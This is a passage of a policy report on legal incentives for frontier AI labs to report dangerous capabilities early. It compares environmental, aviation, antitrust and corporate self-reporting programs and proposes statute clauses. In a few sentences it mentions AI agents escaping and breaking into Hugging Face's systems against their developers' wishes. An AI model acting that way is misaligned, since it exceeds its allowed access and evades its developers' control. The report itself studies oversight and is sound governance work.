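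Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, fell by 20% at the disclosing facilities relative to their matches. The disclosing facilities had previously averaged 1.7 releases a year, so this was a drop of about 0.35 a year. The improvement came mostly from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall was 7%, too small to distinguish from chance.

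Inspectors also visited the disclosing facilities about 17% less often, though again only those with clean records clearly benefited. The reduction in inspections was not an official reward, and the EPA's staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that he would be more suspicious of a facility that confessed, because a mistake in one area suggested mistakes in others.

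The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), concludes that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. So regulators were apparently right to inspect them less. Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* also finds that hazardous waste facilities were inspected less after disclosure, but those with good records benefited less than those with poor ones. Regulators may have rewarded disclosure differently under different laws.

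Matching can't show that disclosure caused the improvement. A new manager might both report old violations and replace old tanks, and the leaks would have stopped even if the EPA had never heard about the violations. The facilities also reported their own releases, although a firm that has just begun auditing itself would, if anything, probably report more of them.

*Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on Short and Toffel's later work, adds that firms keep their promises to police themselves mainly because regulators are watching, and less because of threats. A lab's next model may also differ from its last far more than a factory changes from one year to the next. If officials stopped checking Dunmore because it had once been candid, they would learn little about a later, much more capable model.

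### When states kept audits secret

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own emissions and found that they were much higher than anyone had thought. It told Colorado's regulators, who fined it about $1 million but later settled for much less. Other companies concluded that reporting their own pollution could get them fined, and states began to pass laws protecting firms that audited themselves.

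The laws offer two kinds of protection. A privilege keeps the audit documents out of court, somewhat as if Dunmore could withhold its test logs from the hospital's lawyers. Immunity cancels the penalty for a violation that a firm reports and corrects. By 2003, 20 states had granted both, two had granted only immunity, and four had granted only a privilege. The EPA considered many of these laws too generous and threatened to take back states' authority to enforce federal environmental rules.

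Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tested how statutory rewards for self-auditing affected pollution. They used 22,408 yearly observations of 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, and controlled for fixed differences between industries and states and for national trends. In their main estimates, a privilege reduced toxic emissions by 8% to 16%, while complete immunity raised them by 4.5% to 12%. State policies that copied the EPA's partial discount also seemed to reduce emissions, but this result was less certain. The published version, Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, also finds that privileges reduced pollution and sweeping immunity increased it.

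They attribute the difference to how each protection changes a firm's incentives. Both encourage audits, which help firms catch problems early, but immunity also weakens the incentive to prevent them. Most immunity states also had a privilege, and adding the two estimates suggests that emissions in those states were still about 4% lower than with neither law. Immunity seems to have offset most of the reduction from the privilege.

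The evidence on reporting is almost the opposite. *Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that state immunity laws led more facilities to disclose violations to the EPA, but none that privileges did. If both results are right, privileges led firms to look for problems and fix them without reporting them, while immunity led firms to report more violations but also to pollute more.

Fixing a leaking tank quietly is good enough, because the leak stops, but if Dunmore fixed a problem quietly, hospitals would get no warning. A law that kept Dunmore's test logs secret might therefore lead the lab to test more without telling anyone else what it found.

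### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident to United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

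In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots and others to report such near misses, and promised not to punish most of those who did. But pilots didn't trust the FAA with their reports, because it writes the rules of flying and can suspend their licenses for breaking them. The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which can't punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run this way since 1976.

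A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude sends NASA a report with a detachable strip bearing the pilot's name. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and mail it back. They then remove any other identifying details and keep only the anonymous account. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

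The FAA may still discover the deviation in another way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if they produce a strip showing that they filed the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it. The short limit makes it risky to wait to see whether the FAA has noticed.

The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have lost an enforcement case in the previous five years or shown a lack of basic competence. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule loses the waiver, though the FAA generally still can't use the report itself as evidence. Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with names attached.

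Reporting takes a pilot a few minutes and doesn't make punishment more likely, so pilots have very little reason to keep quiet. NASA received around 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 7,000 a month by the late 2010s, and the total has passed two million. The EPA's offer is much less attractive, because a firm that uses it has to identify itself and pay back what it gained.

These numbers don't show how safe flying is. A rise could mean pilots are making more mistakes, or more of them know about the waiver. Online forms have made reporting easier, airlines' own reporting programs now send many reports to NASA, and both pilots on a flight may describe the same event. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft also gained equipment that warns crews about terrain and other planes. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's audit agency that the FAA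 and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating the system's overall effectiveness.

The system is appealing for AI, and O'Brien and colleagues' proposed coordinator would also be separate from enforcement. But NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, and no agency could do that for one of a handful of labs. The waiver also covers honest mistakes by individuals, whereas Dunmore's decision to release a model after seeing the test result would be a deliberate act by a company.

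A separate FAA program usually spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and fix it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then kept flying them for several more days, on 1,451 flights. The FAA supervisor who took its report knew about the flights and did not stop them. Six of the planes had cracks. After two FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest paid $7.5 million.

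### The race to confess in antitrust

Price fixing is a crime that is very hard to detect, because everyone who knows about it is usually guilty. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered leniency to companies that confess since 1978, but it received only about one application a year under the original program. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, if that company met conditions such as cooperating fully and not having led the conspiracy. It also protected employees who cooperated, and in some cases let the first company to come forward qualify after an investigation had started. Applications soon rose to more than one a month.

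Only one company in each conspiracy can win this protection. The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's had agreed to fix the commissions they charged sellers. Christie's confessed in 2000 and escaped prosecution. Sotheby's paid a $45 million criminal fine, and its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, went to prison. But leniency did not protect Christie's from customers' lawsuits, which each company paid $256 million to settle. In 2004 Congress reduced this risk by letting a leniency applicant that cooperates pay only for the damage it caused. Other cartel members can still owe three times the damage.

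Nobody knows how many cartels exist, so it is hard to tell whether leniency works. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for its effects in the timing of cartel discoveries over 20 years. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as it begins. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall, because there are fewer left to find. He found both changes after 1993. His model estimates that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59%.

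The jump is hard to explain away, though the Justice Department was also turning its attention to large international cartels in the 1990s. The later fall is more ambiguous, since the remaining cartels may have learned to hide better. The same test would be even harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. Labs should have more to report as models improve, so the number of reports might never fall even if the program succeeds.

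The program works because each member of a cartel has to worry about the others. Suppose a member faces a $100 million fine and a 20% chance that officials will uncover the cartel unaided. Confessing first would avoid the fine but cost the company $30 million in lost profits and lawsuits. If it fully trusts its partners, silence costs only $20 million on average, so it keeps quiet. But if a partner confesses first, it will owe the full $100 million. Confessing first becomes cheaper once the company thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that a partner will confess. If it has four partners, a 4% chance that any given one will confess is enough.

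Dunmore has no partner that could turn it in. Another lab could report that its own model can attack hospitals, and officials might then ask Dunmore about its model, but the other lab couldn't hand over Dunmore's test results. With the same numbers, Dunmore would compare $20 million with $30 million and stay silent. The leniency figures are therefore poor evidence of how a lab acting alone would respond to the same offer.

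The people who could expose Dunmore are its employees and outside testers. If one of them might go to the government, Dunmore has a reason to report first. But employees have much less to reveal about a canceled test than about a dangerous result, so the risk of exposure could also give Dunmore another reason not to run the test.

### The Justice Department's offer to other companies

The Justice Department has also tried to get companies to confess to other crimes, including foreign bribery and fraud, without making conspirators race to confess first. In May 2025 its Criminal Division revised its self-reporting policy to make the reward more certain. Previously, a company that disclosed a crime, cooperated and fixed the problem got only a presumption that prosecutors would drop the case. Now they will drop it unless there are aggravating facts, such as severe harm or a recent conviction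 for something similar. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all corporate crime apart from antitrust.

| What the company does | What it can usually expect |
|---|---|
| Discloses the crime promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, with no aggravating facts | No prosecution, but it must give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims |
| Does the same, but discloses too late to qualify or has aggravating facts | An agreement instead of a prosecution, with up to 75% off the fine |
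| Cooperates and fixes the problem, but never discloses it | Up to 50% off the fine |

To qualify for the first row, a company must normally come forward before the department knows about the crime and before there is an imminent threat of exposure. OpenAI might have had trouble meeting a rule like this, because Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI came forward.

An exception in the policy creates a race similar to the one in antitrust. If an employee reports a crime inside the company and also tells the department, the company can still qualify by disclosing the crime within 120 days of the internal report. Since 2024 the department has offered some of these employees a share of the money it recovers, which gives their employers a reason to meet the deadline.

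The discounts in the lower rows weaken the offer in the top row. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine, must give up its profits if it reports or is caught, and has a 20% chance of being caught. If prosecutors gave no discount to companies that waited, the company would report any crime that had earned it less than $25 million. If a company that waits can still get half off by cooperating, that figure falls to $12.5 million. Prosecutors want help from the companies they catch, but the larger the discount they give for it, the less reason other companies have to come forward early.

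The record since the revision is short. In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had disclosed that a subsidiary in India paid about $1.5 million in bribes to officials at state-owned banks. Liberty Mutual gave up about $4.7 million in profits. This was the kind of result the policy offered, but the company had disclosed the bribes in early 2024, more than a year before the revision, so it can't have done so because of the new terms.

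Companies also remain unsure how quickly they must report. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* finds that the government hasn't clearly defined "timely," so a disclosure that a company considers timely may not qualify. Prosecutors want all the relevant facts, but they want them very early, often before a company has finished its own investigation. Dunmore would face the same conflict if its testers needed another month to be sure of their result. The EPA's 21-day and NASA's ten-day limits are cruder, but they give companies a definite deadline.

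Meanwhile, the risk of getting caught has changed. President Trump paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it that June under narrower guidelines. A company that thinks prosecutors are less interested in its kind of crime has less reason to confess, even on better terms. If disclosures of foreign bribery fall over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether companies disliked the terms for self-reporting or had stopped worrying about prosecution.

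## What assurances have AI labs been offered, and whom do they bind?

American officials designed all of those programs for other industries. In November 2026 the White House began offering companies something similar for reporting cyberattacks and security flaws. Accounts of the offer differ on whether it includes AI labs.

### The White House's advice to regulators

*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, describes the November 12 meeting of President Trump's AI task force, relying on a statement from an administration spokesperson. Vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed ways to get banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks and security flaws "without fear of legal consequences".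 On this account, the legal relief would go to infrastructure operators rather than to the labs covered by the reporting standards.

Other accounts are broader. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a newsletter from CSIS, a Washington research institute. According to this summary, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and to protect infrastructure operators from punitive action. Those companies could include AI labs. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, goes further and reports that the task force wanted agencies not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's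 news page, also applies the 12 months to AI companies, but it dates the meeting two days late and isn't strong evidence. Reuters is probably the most reliable source, although its story doesn't mention the 12 months.

On December 7 the White House sent federal agencies a memo telling them to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and take any lawful steps needed to encourage voluntary information sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the flaws they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, described the memo as a message to the owners of critical infrastructure "and other sectors"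 (The News International, 2026, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*). AI labs could be among those other sectors, but Clayton didn't name them.

The reports also differ on what the 12 months are for. Stan describes a year in which agencies encourage companies to share. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. If it is a deadline, Dunmore could report its finding now and not learn until December 2027 how the agencies would treat it. If it is a year of lenient treatment, Dunmore would still need an agency to promise that treatment, because the memo instructs agencies and doesn't itself excuse anyone. None of these reports names an agency that has changed its policy, though the memo was only a day old when the December stories appeared.

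### What would the memo give a lab?

The memo may be worth more to a hospital that reports a break-in than to Dunmore. The hospital could use federal leniency because the federal health department can fine it for failing to protect patients' records. Banks and power companies also have federal regulators with detailed security rules, but no federal agency enforces comparable safety rules for frontier labs. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a lab that misleads its customers, and the SEC can act against a company that misleads investors, which matters more to Anthropic now that it has filed to sell shares to the public. Beyond that, federal regulators have few grounds to penalize a lab.

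The memo also covers only some of what a lab might worry about. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face is plainly a cybersecurity incident. Dunmore's finding probably qualifies only in part, as it did under the 2015 threat-sharing law. A finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon seems to fall outside the memo.

The meaning of "voluntary" is also unclear. In October the same task force called disclosure an obligation for labs and put Michael in charge of designing a process for them to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A report Dunmore files through that process would probably still be voluntary, since the October statement had no legal force, but Dunmore's lawyers would want an agency to confirm it. The question will get harder in January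 2027, when a New York law will begin requiring labs to report the worst incidents to the state. A regulator could then decide that a lab deserves no credit for also reporting those incidents to federal officials.

The memo doesn't address the threat of lawsuits, which the administration has meanwhile encouraged. The White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays. The two policies are compatible, because regulators can be lenient with a company that reports while its victims remain free to sue. But a lab that keeps quiet because it fears lawsuits would gain very little from that leniency. It also can't easily estimate its legal risk, because American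 law may not cover AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, according to experts who spoke to reporters.

### How long would a federal promise last?

Federal agencies generally have five years from a violation to seek a fine, and prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes. Suppose Dunmore reports its finding, then releases the model in January 2027, and the release breaks a federal rule. The government could act until January 2032. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different administration would control enforcement for the last three of those five years.

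That administration could withdraw the memo on its first day, as happened with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required developers of the largest models to send the government their safety test results, and it lasted less than 15 months. Presidential memos also normally include a clause saying that they create no rights enforceable in court, and earlier cases on mistaken official advice give Dunmore little protection outside criminal law.

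A promise to a named company is firmer. Courts treat an agreement not to prosecute much like a contract, though it usually binds only the office that signed it. The Justice Department's March 2026 policy on self-reporting covers labs as it does other companies, so a lab whose AI agents had broken into someone's computers could report it and ask the department not to prosecute. This may be the most concrete federal assurance that a lab can now get. But the policy applies only to crimes, so it doesn't help Dunmore, which has none to report. Even an agent's unplanned break-in may not qualify, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

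The News International describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the 2015 threat-sharing law. The memo could replace only a small part of that law, because a president can tell agencies to hold back but can't order a judge to dismiss a private lawsuit.

### Protections in state law

Texas offers an unusually direct reward for testing. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including red teaming, or through feedback from other people. The same protection covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as that of the federal standards agency NIST. Fines for violations that a company can't fix run from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

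The defense doesn't require the company to tell the state what it found or to fix it, although a separate provision gives companies 60 days to fix a problem after the attorney general notifies them. In the earlier worked example, a rule like this would give Dunmore a reason to run a $0.3 million test, because skipping it would cost $1.2 million on average. But Dunmore would owe nothing after finding a hazard, so it would have no reason to report it.

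The defense can't help Dunmore in any case, because Dunmore hasn't violated the Texas act. The act applies to labs that offer their models in Texas, but it mostly bans building or using AI for a bad purpose, such as inciting people to commit crimes or discriminating unlawfully. Dunmore never intended its model to attack hospitals. It's also hard to see how testing a model could reveal a violation that depends on what the company intended.

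Colorado's 2024 AI act set stricter conditions for its defense than Texas did. A company could use it only if it had found the violation through testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, had fixed it, and had otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Developers also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. This combination of a reporting duty and a defense for companies that fix violations is closer to what hospitals would need than the Texas version. But the act covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, not catastrophic risks. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and then moved to replace it with a narrower law, so even before the defense had protected anyone, companies had reason to doubt that they could rely on it.

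Among state protections, a short exception in California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing Dunmore's problem. The law forbids labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that publishes a careful but mistaken assessment of how much its model helps with biological weapons therefore has a defense against a state fine, unless it knew the assessment was wrong. The exception makes it safer to publish a risk assessment, but it doesn't protect the lab from a legal case over the model's release.

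### Protections in Europe

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised programs in which a company develops and tests an AI system, usually before selling it, under a plan agreed with officials. Officials can't fine the company for violating the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The company must still pay for any damage its testing causes to others, and officials can stop the testing if they find serious risks that nobody can reduce.

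The sandbox rule is a sensible bargain because a company gets the protection only by showing officials its system early, and the people it harms keep their claims. But the rule wasn't designed for frontier labs. National authorities run most sandboxes, while the European Commission can separately fine developers of general-purpose models. The rule bars fines by "the authorities", and a lab couldn't safely assume that this includes the Commission. The rule would also protect Dunmore's supervised testing more clearly than a later release to millions of users.

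The Commission itself made labs a promise. Their duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission said that for the first year it would not treat signatories of the Code of Practice as violating the Act merely because they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. It would assume good faith and work with them. That year ended on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the Code and might try to rely on the promise, but it would be a weak defense for a break-in because it only covered unfinished compliance work.

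Signing still has some value, because the Commission must take a lab's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Act doesn't specify a discount, so a lab can't calculate how much it would save. The Commission could also give a signatory that reported late the same credit as one that reported on time.

### Proposals that reward reporting

Researchers proposed more suitable protections before any American state had a frontier AI law. Kolt and colleagues proposed a statutory safe harbor for reporting, and O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government coordinator. The two would work well together, because a lab could report to the coordinator without adding to its legal risk.

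The hospital could still sue Dunmore over a weak filter and use the original test logs. Unless Congress passed a law overriding state powers, a coordinator's promise wouldn't bind a state attorney general, who might demand the report from Dunmore directly. Supporters can reasonably argue that a shield should go no further, because Dunmore would have faced the same lawsuit if it had stayed silent. A lab could object that such a modest offer may not change whether it reports.

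The shield that Brundage and colleagues would tie to outside audits offers labs more but also requires more of them. If an attacker got past Dunmore's filters, a court would have to consider whether they were as good as anyone could have made them, given what the testers had found. A frightening test result would help Dunmore if it had led to better filters and hurt it otherwise. This would give a lab a reason to act on its findings, although an auditor wouldn't necessarily pass them to the government.

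Labs may be audited before they get any such protection. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force's chairs and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. More outsiders will soon know what labs have found. A nonbinding accord can't stop what they learn from being used in a lawsuit, so labs may try to limit what auditors write down.

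In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a much larger trade to the federal government, a voluntary partnership in which labs would share what they learned about their models and get relief from state AI laws. One argument for this is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow and that federal agencies have more expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. But the relief would cover all of a lab's conduct, including matters it had never reported, in return for information that might be quite routine.

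### Broader limits on liability

Some bills would limit labs' liability without requiring them to report dangerous findings to anyone. A useful test of such a bill is whether a lab would lose its protection if it hid a dangerous finding.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors that their AI makes when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use it to serve clients. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, explain its known limits and update this information within 30 days of discovering a significant new way it fails. Reckless developers would get no protection. Supporters argue that professionals are already responsible for the tools they choose and need to know a tool's weaknesses to choose sensibly. Critics object that a patient could lose the right to sue the company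 best placed to prevent the error.

The RISE Act partly passes the test, since a developer that hid a known failure could lose its immunity. But the Act deals with wrong answers, and Dunmore's model attacks hospitals because it works well. An attacker also isn't a professional serving a client, so the hospital could still sue the developer.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect a frontier developer from liability when its model contributes to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocols and reports. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing for consistent rules that reduce serious risks while letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency requirements shouldn't come with protection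 from liability.

A lab could publish the required documents, leave a dangerous result out of them, and still claim the shield unless a plaintiff proved recklessness. Because the shield applies only above a damage threshold, a lab that was careless but not reckless could owe $900 million for a disaster that cost $900 million, and nothing for one that cost $2 billion. Dunmore would remain liable for an ordinary attack on one hospital but might escape liability for an attack on the whole health system.

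Some limit on liability is defensible, because no lab could pay for the worst catastrophes and insurers may refuse to cover them. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act caps what nuclear companies owe after an accident, but it also makes them buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund so that victims can be compensated. SB 3444 would remove victims' claims against the lab without providing such a fund.

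The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, made a similar argument about cybersecurity in November 2026, when it attacked a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that this could make a bad problem much worse at a time when AI is revealing flaws at an alarming rate. The bill isn't about AI labs, but the objection applies equally well to them, because excusing companies that could prevent new dangers harms the public more when those dangers appear more often.

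### Who could still act against a lab?

The table shows what each measure would leave open for a frontier lab. The last two rows describe bills.

| Measure | Private lawsuits | State attorneys general | Criminal charges | European regulators | A later government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Still possible | Still free to act | Still possible unless prosecutors make their own promise | Still free to act | Can withdraw it at any time |
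| Texas testing defense | Still possible under other laws | Only Texas is limited, and only under this act | Still possible | Still free to act | State legislators can repeal it |
| California's good-faith exception | Still possible | Only California is limited, and only for certain statements | Still possible | Still free to act | State legislators can repeal it |
| EU sandbox rule | Still possible | Still free to act | Still possible | Can't impose some fines | EU legislators can change it |
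| RISE Act | Blocked for some errors in professional work | Unclear for those same errors | Still possible | Still free to act | Congress can repeal it |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Blocked for some catastrophes under Illinois law | Illinois might lose some claims | Still possible | Still free to act | State legislators can repeal it |

No measure in force would stop the hospital from suing Dunmore. The broad bills would stop some private lawsuits, but they would provide the least early warning of dangers in return.

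State lawsuits are the hardest legal risk for the White House to remove. California sued OpenAI four days after the task force discussed legal relief, and the December memo would not have prevented that suit. Congress could limit such cases by overriding state law, as OpenAI has asked it to do, but would then have to decide whether a lab must report anything in return. Congress cannot override the European Commission, so a lab that sells its models in Europe would need a separate promise there.

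## How could early reporting be rewarded without creating a loophole?

None of these measures would lead Dunmore to warn hospitals. A better scheme would protect the act of reporting and leave the lab answerable for everything else it does. It would have to be a federal statute, because only Congress can bind federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs at once. It might be added to an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, and it covers independent evaluation and reporting at frontier labs, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

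The thresholds and deadlines suggested for the clauses are only illustrative.

### What must a lab report, and by when?

The duty to report should depend on what testers observe, so that a lab can't avoid it by calling a result "preliminary". Suppose the statute lists certain attacks and requires a lab to report if its model raises the success rate of moderately skilled people on any of them by at least 20 percentage points. At Dunmore, 9 of 20 testers break into a simulated hospital network with the model's help, and none of another 20 do so without it. The gap is 45 percentage points, so Dunmore has to report.

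Product-safety law already works somewhat like this. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) describes a "working model" the agency has also tried, which shielded participating firms from late-reporting penalties if they followed objective reporting criteria.

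Any list will omit attacks that nobody has thought of, and a lab could design a test to score 19 points. The same protection should therefore also cover voluntary reports of anything a lab's staff reasonably believe could cause mass harm.

A lab should send a short notice within 72 hours of any employee or contractor seeing the result, and a full report within 14 days. These deadlines would stop the lab from waiting to see whether anyone else finds out. O'Brien and colleagues list the lack of deadlines among the gaps in current arrangements. Companies have 24 hours under product-safety law, although CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* allows a company that is truly uncertain a reasonable time to investigate, and encourages it to report in the meantime. A short deadline will produce false alarms, so labs should be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty.

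### How would the statute get labs to test?

A lab could avoid every deadline by not testing its model. The statute should require a baseline set of tests during training and again at least 30 days before release, extending the commitments that signatories make under the EU's Code of Practice. The statute should also specify how many testers are needed, how much time they get and that they must use a helpful-only model, because otherwise a weak test could satisfy the requirement. Labs should register each test before starting it, so that there is a record of any test they abandon.

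A statute that rewards early reporting should say explicitly that required reports qualify. EPA gives no Audit Policy credit for violations that a firm finds through legally required monitoring. The Justice Department's self-reporting policy likewise excludes misconduct that a company already had to disclose to the department (Davis Polk, 2026). A statute that copied these American rules would disqualify nearly every report that its own testing duty produced.

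A disclosure duty may also lead labs to investigate less. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a manager who can consider one project or two. Considering both raises the manager's payoff from 4 to 5, but if the manager must disclose both, critics can later point to the rejected one. If that criticism lowers the payoff by between 1 and 2, mandatory disclosure makes the manager stop considering the second project. A lab might similarly stop running exploratory tests that the law doesn't require. To reduce this effect, the statute could keep the logs of those tests confidential and impose no procedural fines for them. Labs would still have to report a dangerous result, so the duty would still discourage some testing.

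### What would the lab gain?

The main reward would be use protection, meaning that neither regulators nor private plaintiffs could use what a company reports against it. Companies want something like this because their own findings can become evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues explain that companies bury the results of internal investigations for this reason, and there are signs of this in cyber insurance.

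A lab might try to make a damning email unusable by attaching it to the report. The statute should count a document as independent evidence if it existed before the report or the lab had to keep it anyway, even when the report led officials to it. This protects labs less than the *Kastigar* rule would, because that rule would bar evidence found through the report.

The statute could also reduce fines for procedural faults, such as a late filing or a test with too few people. It should not reduce them for releasing a dangerous model, deceiving customers or breaking into computers. Otherwise a lab could confess to reduce its punishment for the conduct that the public most needs to deter.

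The chemical industry provides a precedent. Since 1977, American companies have had to tell the EPA about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, including from their own studies. Companies said that very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies they should have reported, so EPA (1991) announced a one-time program. Under its terms, a company paid a fixed penalty for each study it handed over and neither admitted nor denied a violation (EPA, 2015).

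A discount for late paperwork would not help Dunmore if it files on time. It would gain only use protection and a quick official answer about its filters. This reward is modest, but Ding gives a reason to keep it that way, since large rewards for public warnings can speed up rivals.

### Who would lose the lower fines?

The table lists five exclusions. Each removes the discount on fines, but only a dishonest report should also lose its use protection. If late reports lost it too, a lab that missed the deadline would have little reason to report.

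The exclusion for early release is adapted from CPSC's *Fast Track Recall Program*. A company that joins must immediately stop selling the product. In return, the agency's staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard.

| A lab loses the discount if it | Abuse this prevents | Precedent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already caused serious harm | Confessing to reduce the bill for a disaster | EPA Audit Policy | The lab has less reason to be candid just when officials need details |
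| Releases the model before officials answer or their deadline passes | Treating the report as a permit | Fast Track recalls | Officials may hold up a safe model |
| Deliberately hides an important result | Reporting mild findings and burying the worst one | Tax rulings, which don't protect applicants who omit a controlling fact | Officials have to prove intent |
| Repeats a fault within three years | Relying on forgiveness every time | EPA Audit Policy | Labs that test more have more chances to make mistakes |
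| Reports what officials already knew or were about to learn | Confessing only after a leak | Justice Department policy | A lab that suspects a leak may decide it's too late to report |

The exclusion for repeat conduct must be based on how often a lab has been at fault, not on how often it has reported dangerous capabilities. A lab that reports dangerous hacking skills in three successive models is complying with the law.

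### What must the lab do after reporting?

Between giving first notice and getting an answer, the lab should not give anyone new access to the model except to test or fix it. It should also preserve its logs, messages and a copy of the model as tested. Otherwise Dunmore could retrain the model and leave outsiders nothing to check. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends specifying what data developers must preserve after incidents, and the same rule makes sense for findings. The drawback is that a stored copy of a dangerous model would be a target for theft.

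A lab could also report a problem and then do nothing about it. GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures and officials to check that the fixes are made. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, companies in that program need a corrective plan that is ready to carry out within 20 working days. Dunmore could have the same deadline for its plan, and would have to finish the work before release. It might, however, rush out a poor filter to meet the deadline.

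An outside evaluator should then repeat the decisive tests, so that the lab can't certify its own repair. O'Brien and colleagues note that there is no clear way to settle disagreements between a lab and its contracted evaluators about how serious a finding is. The evaluator's view could stand until a small panel decides, within a week. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an organization should not both serve a developer and audit it. Following that rule will be expensive because few people understand both AI development and a field such as biological weapons, as the same workshop found.

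Evaluators also can't be sure that they have seen everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal what a lab left out.

Protection for the report should be permanent, because a lawsuit may come years later. But the official answer about safeguards should expire, since a lab could otherwise keep citing it after changing the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Workshop participants generally thought that risk estimates should be updated in response to new evidence as well as on a schedule.

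An answer could cover one version of a model with one set of filters, and expire after 90 days, after a major change or when someone gets past the filters. Officials could withdraw it earlier if they gave reasons, but could not punish the lab for having relied on it honestly. Constant reviews would be too burdensome for a lab that updates its model every week. For minor updates, the lab could rerun a short set of tests and would only need to notify officials if the scores stayed below the trigger.

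### Who would hear about the finding?

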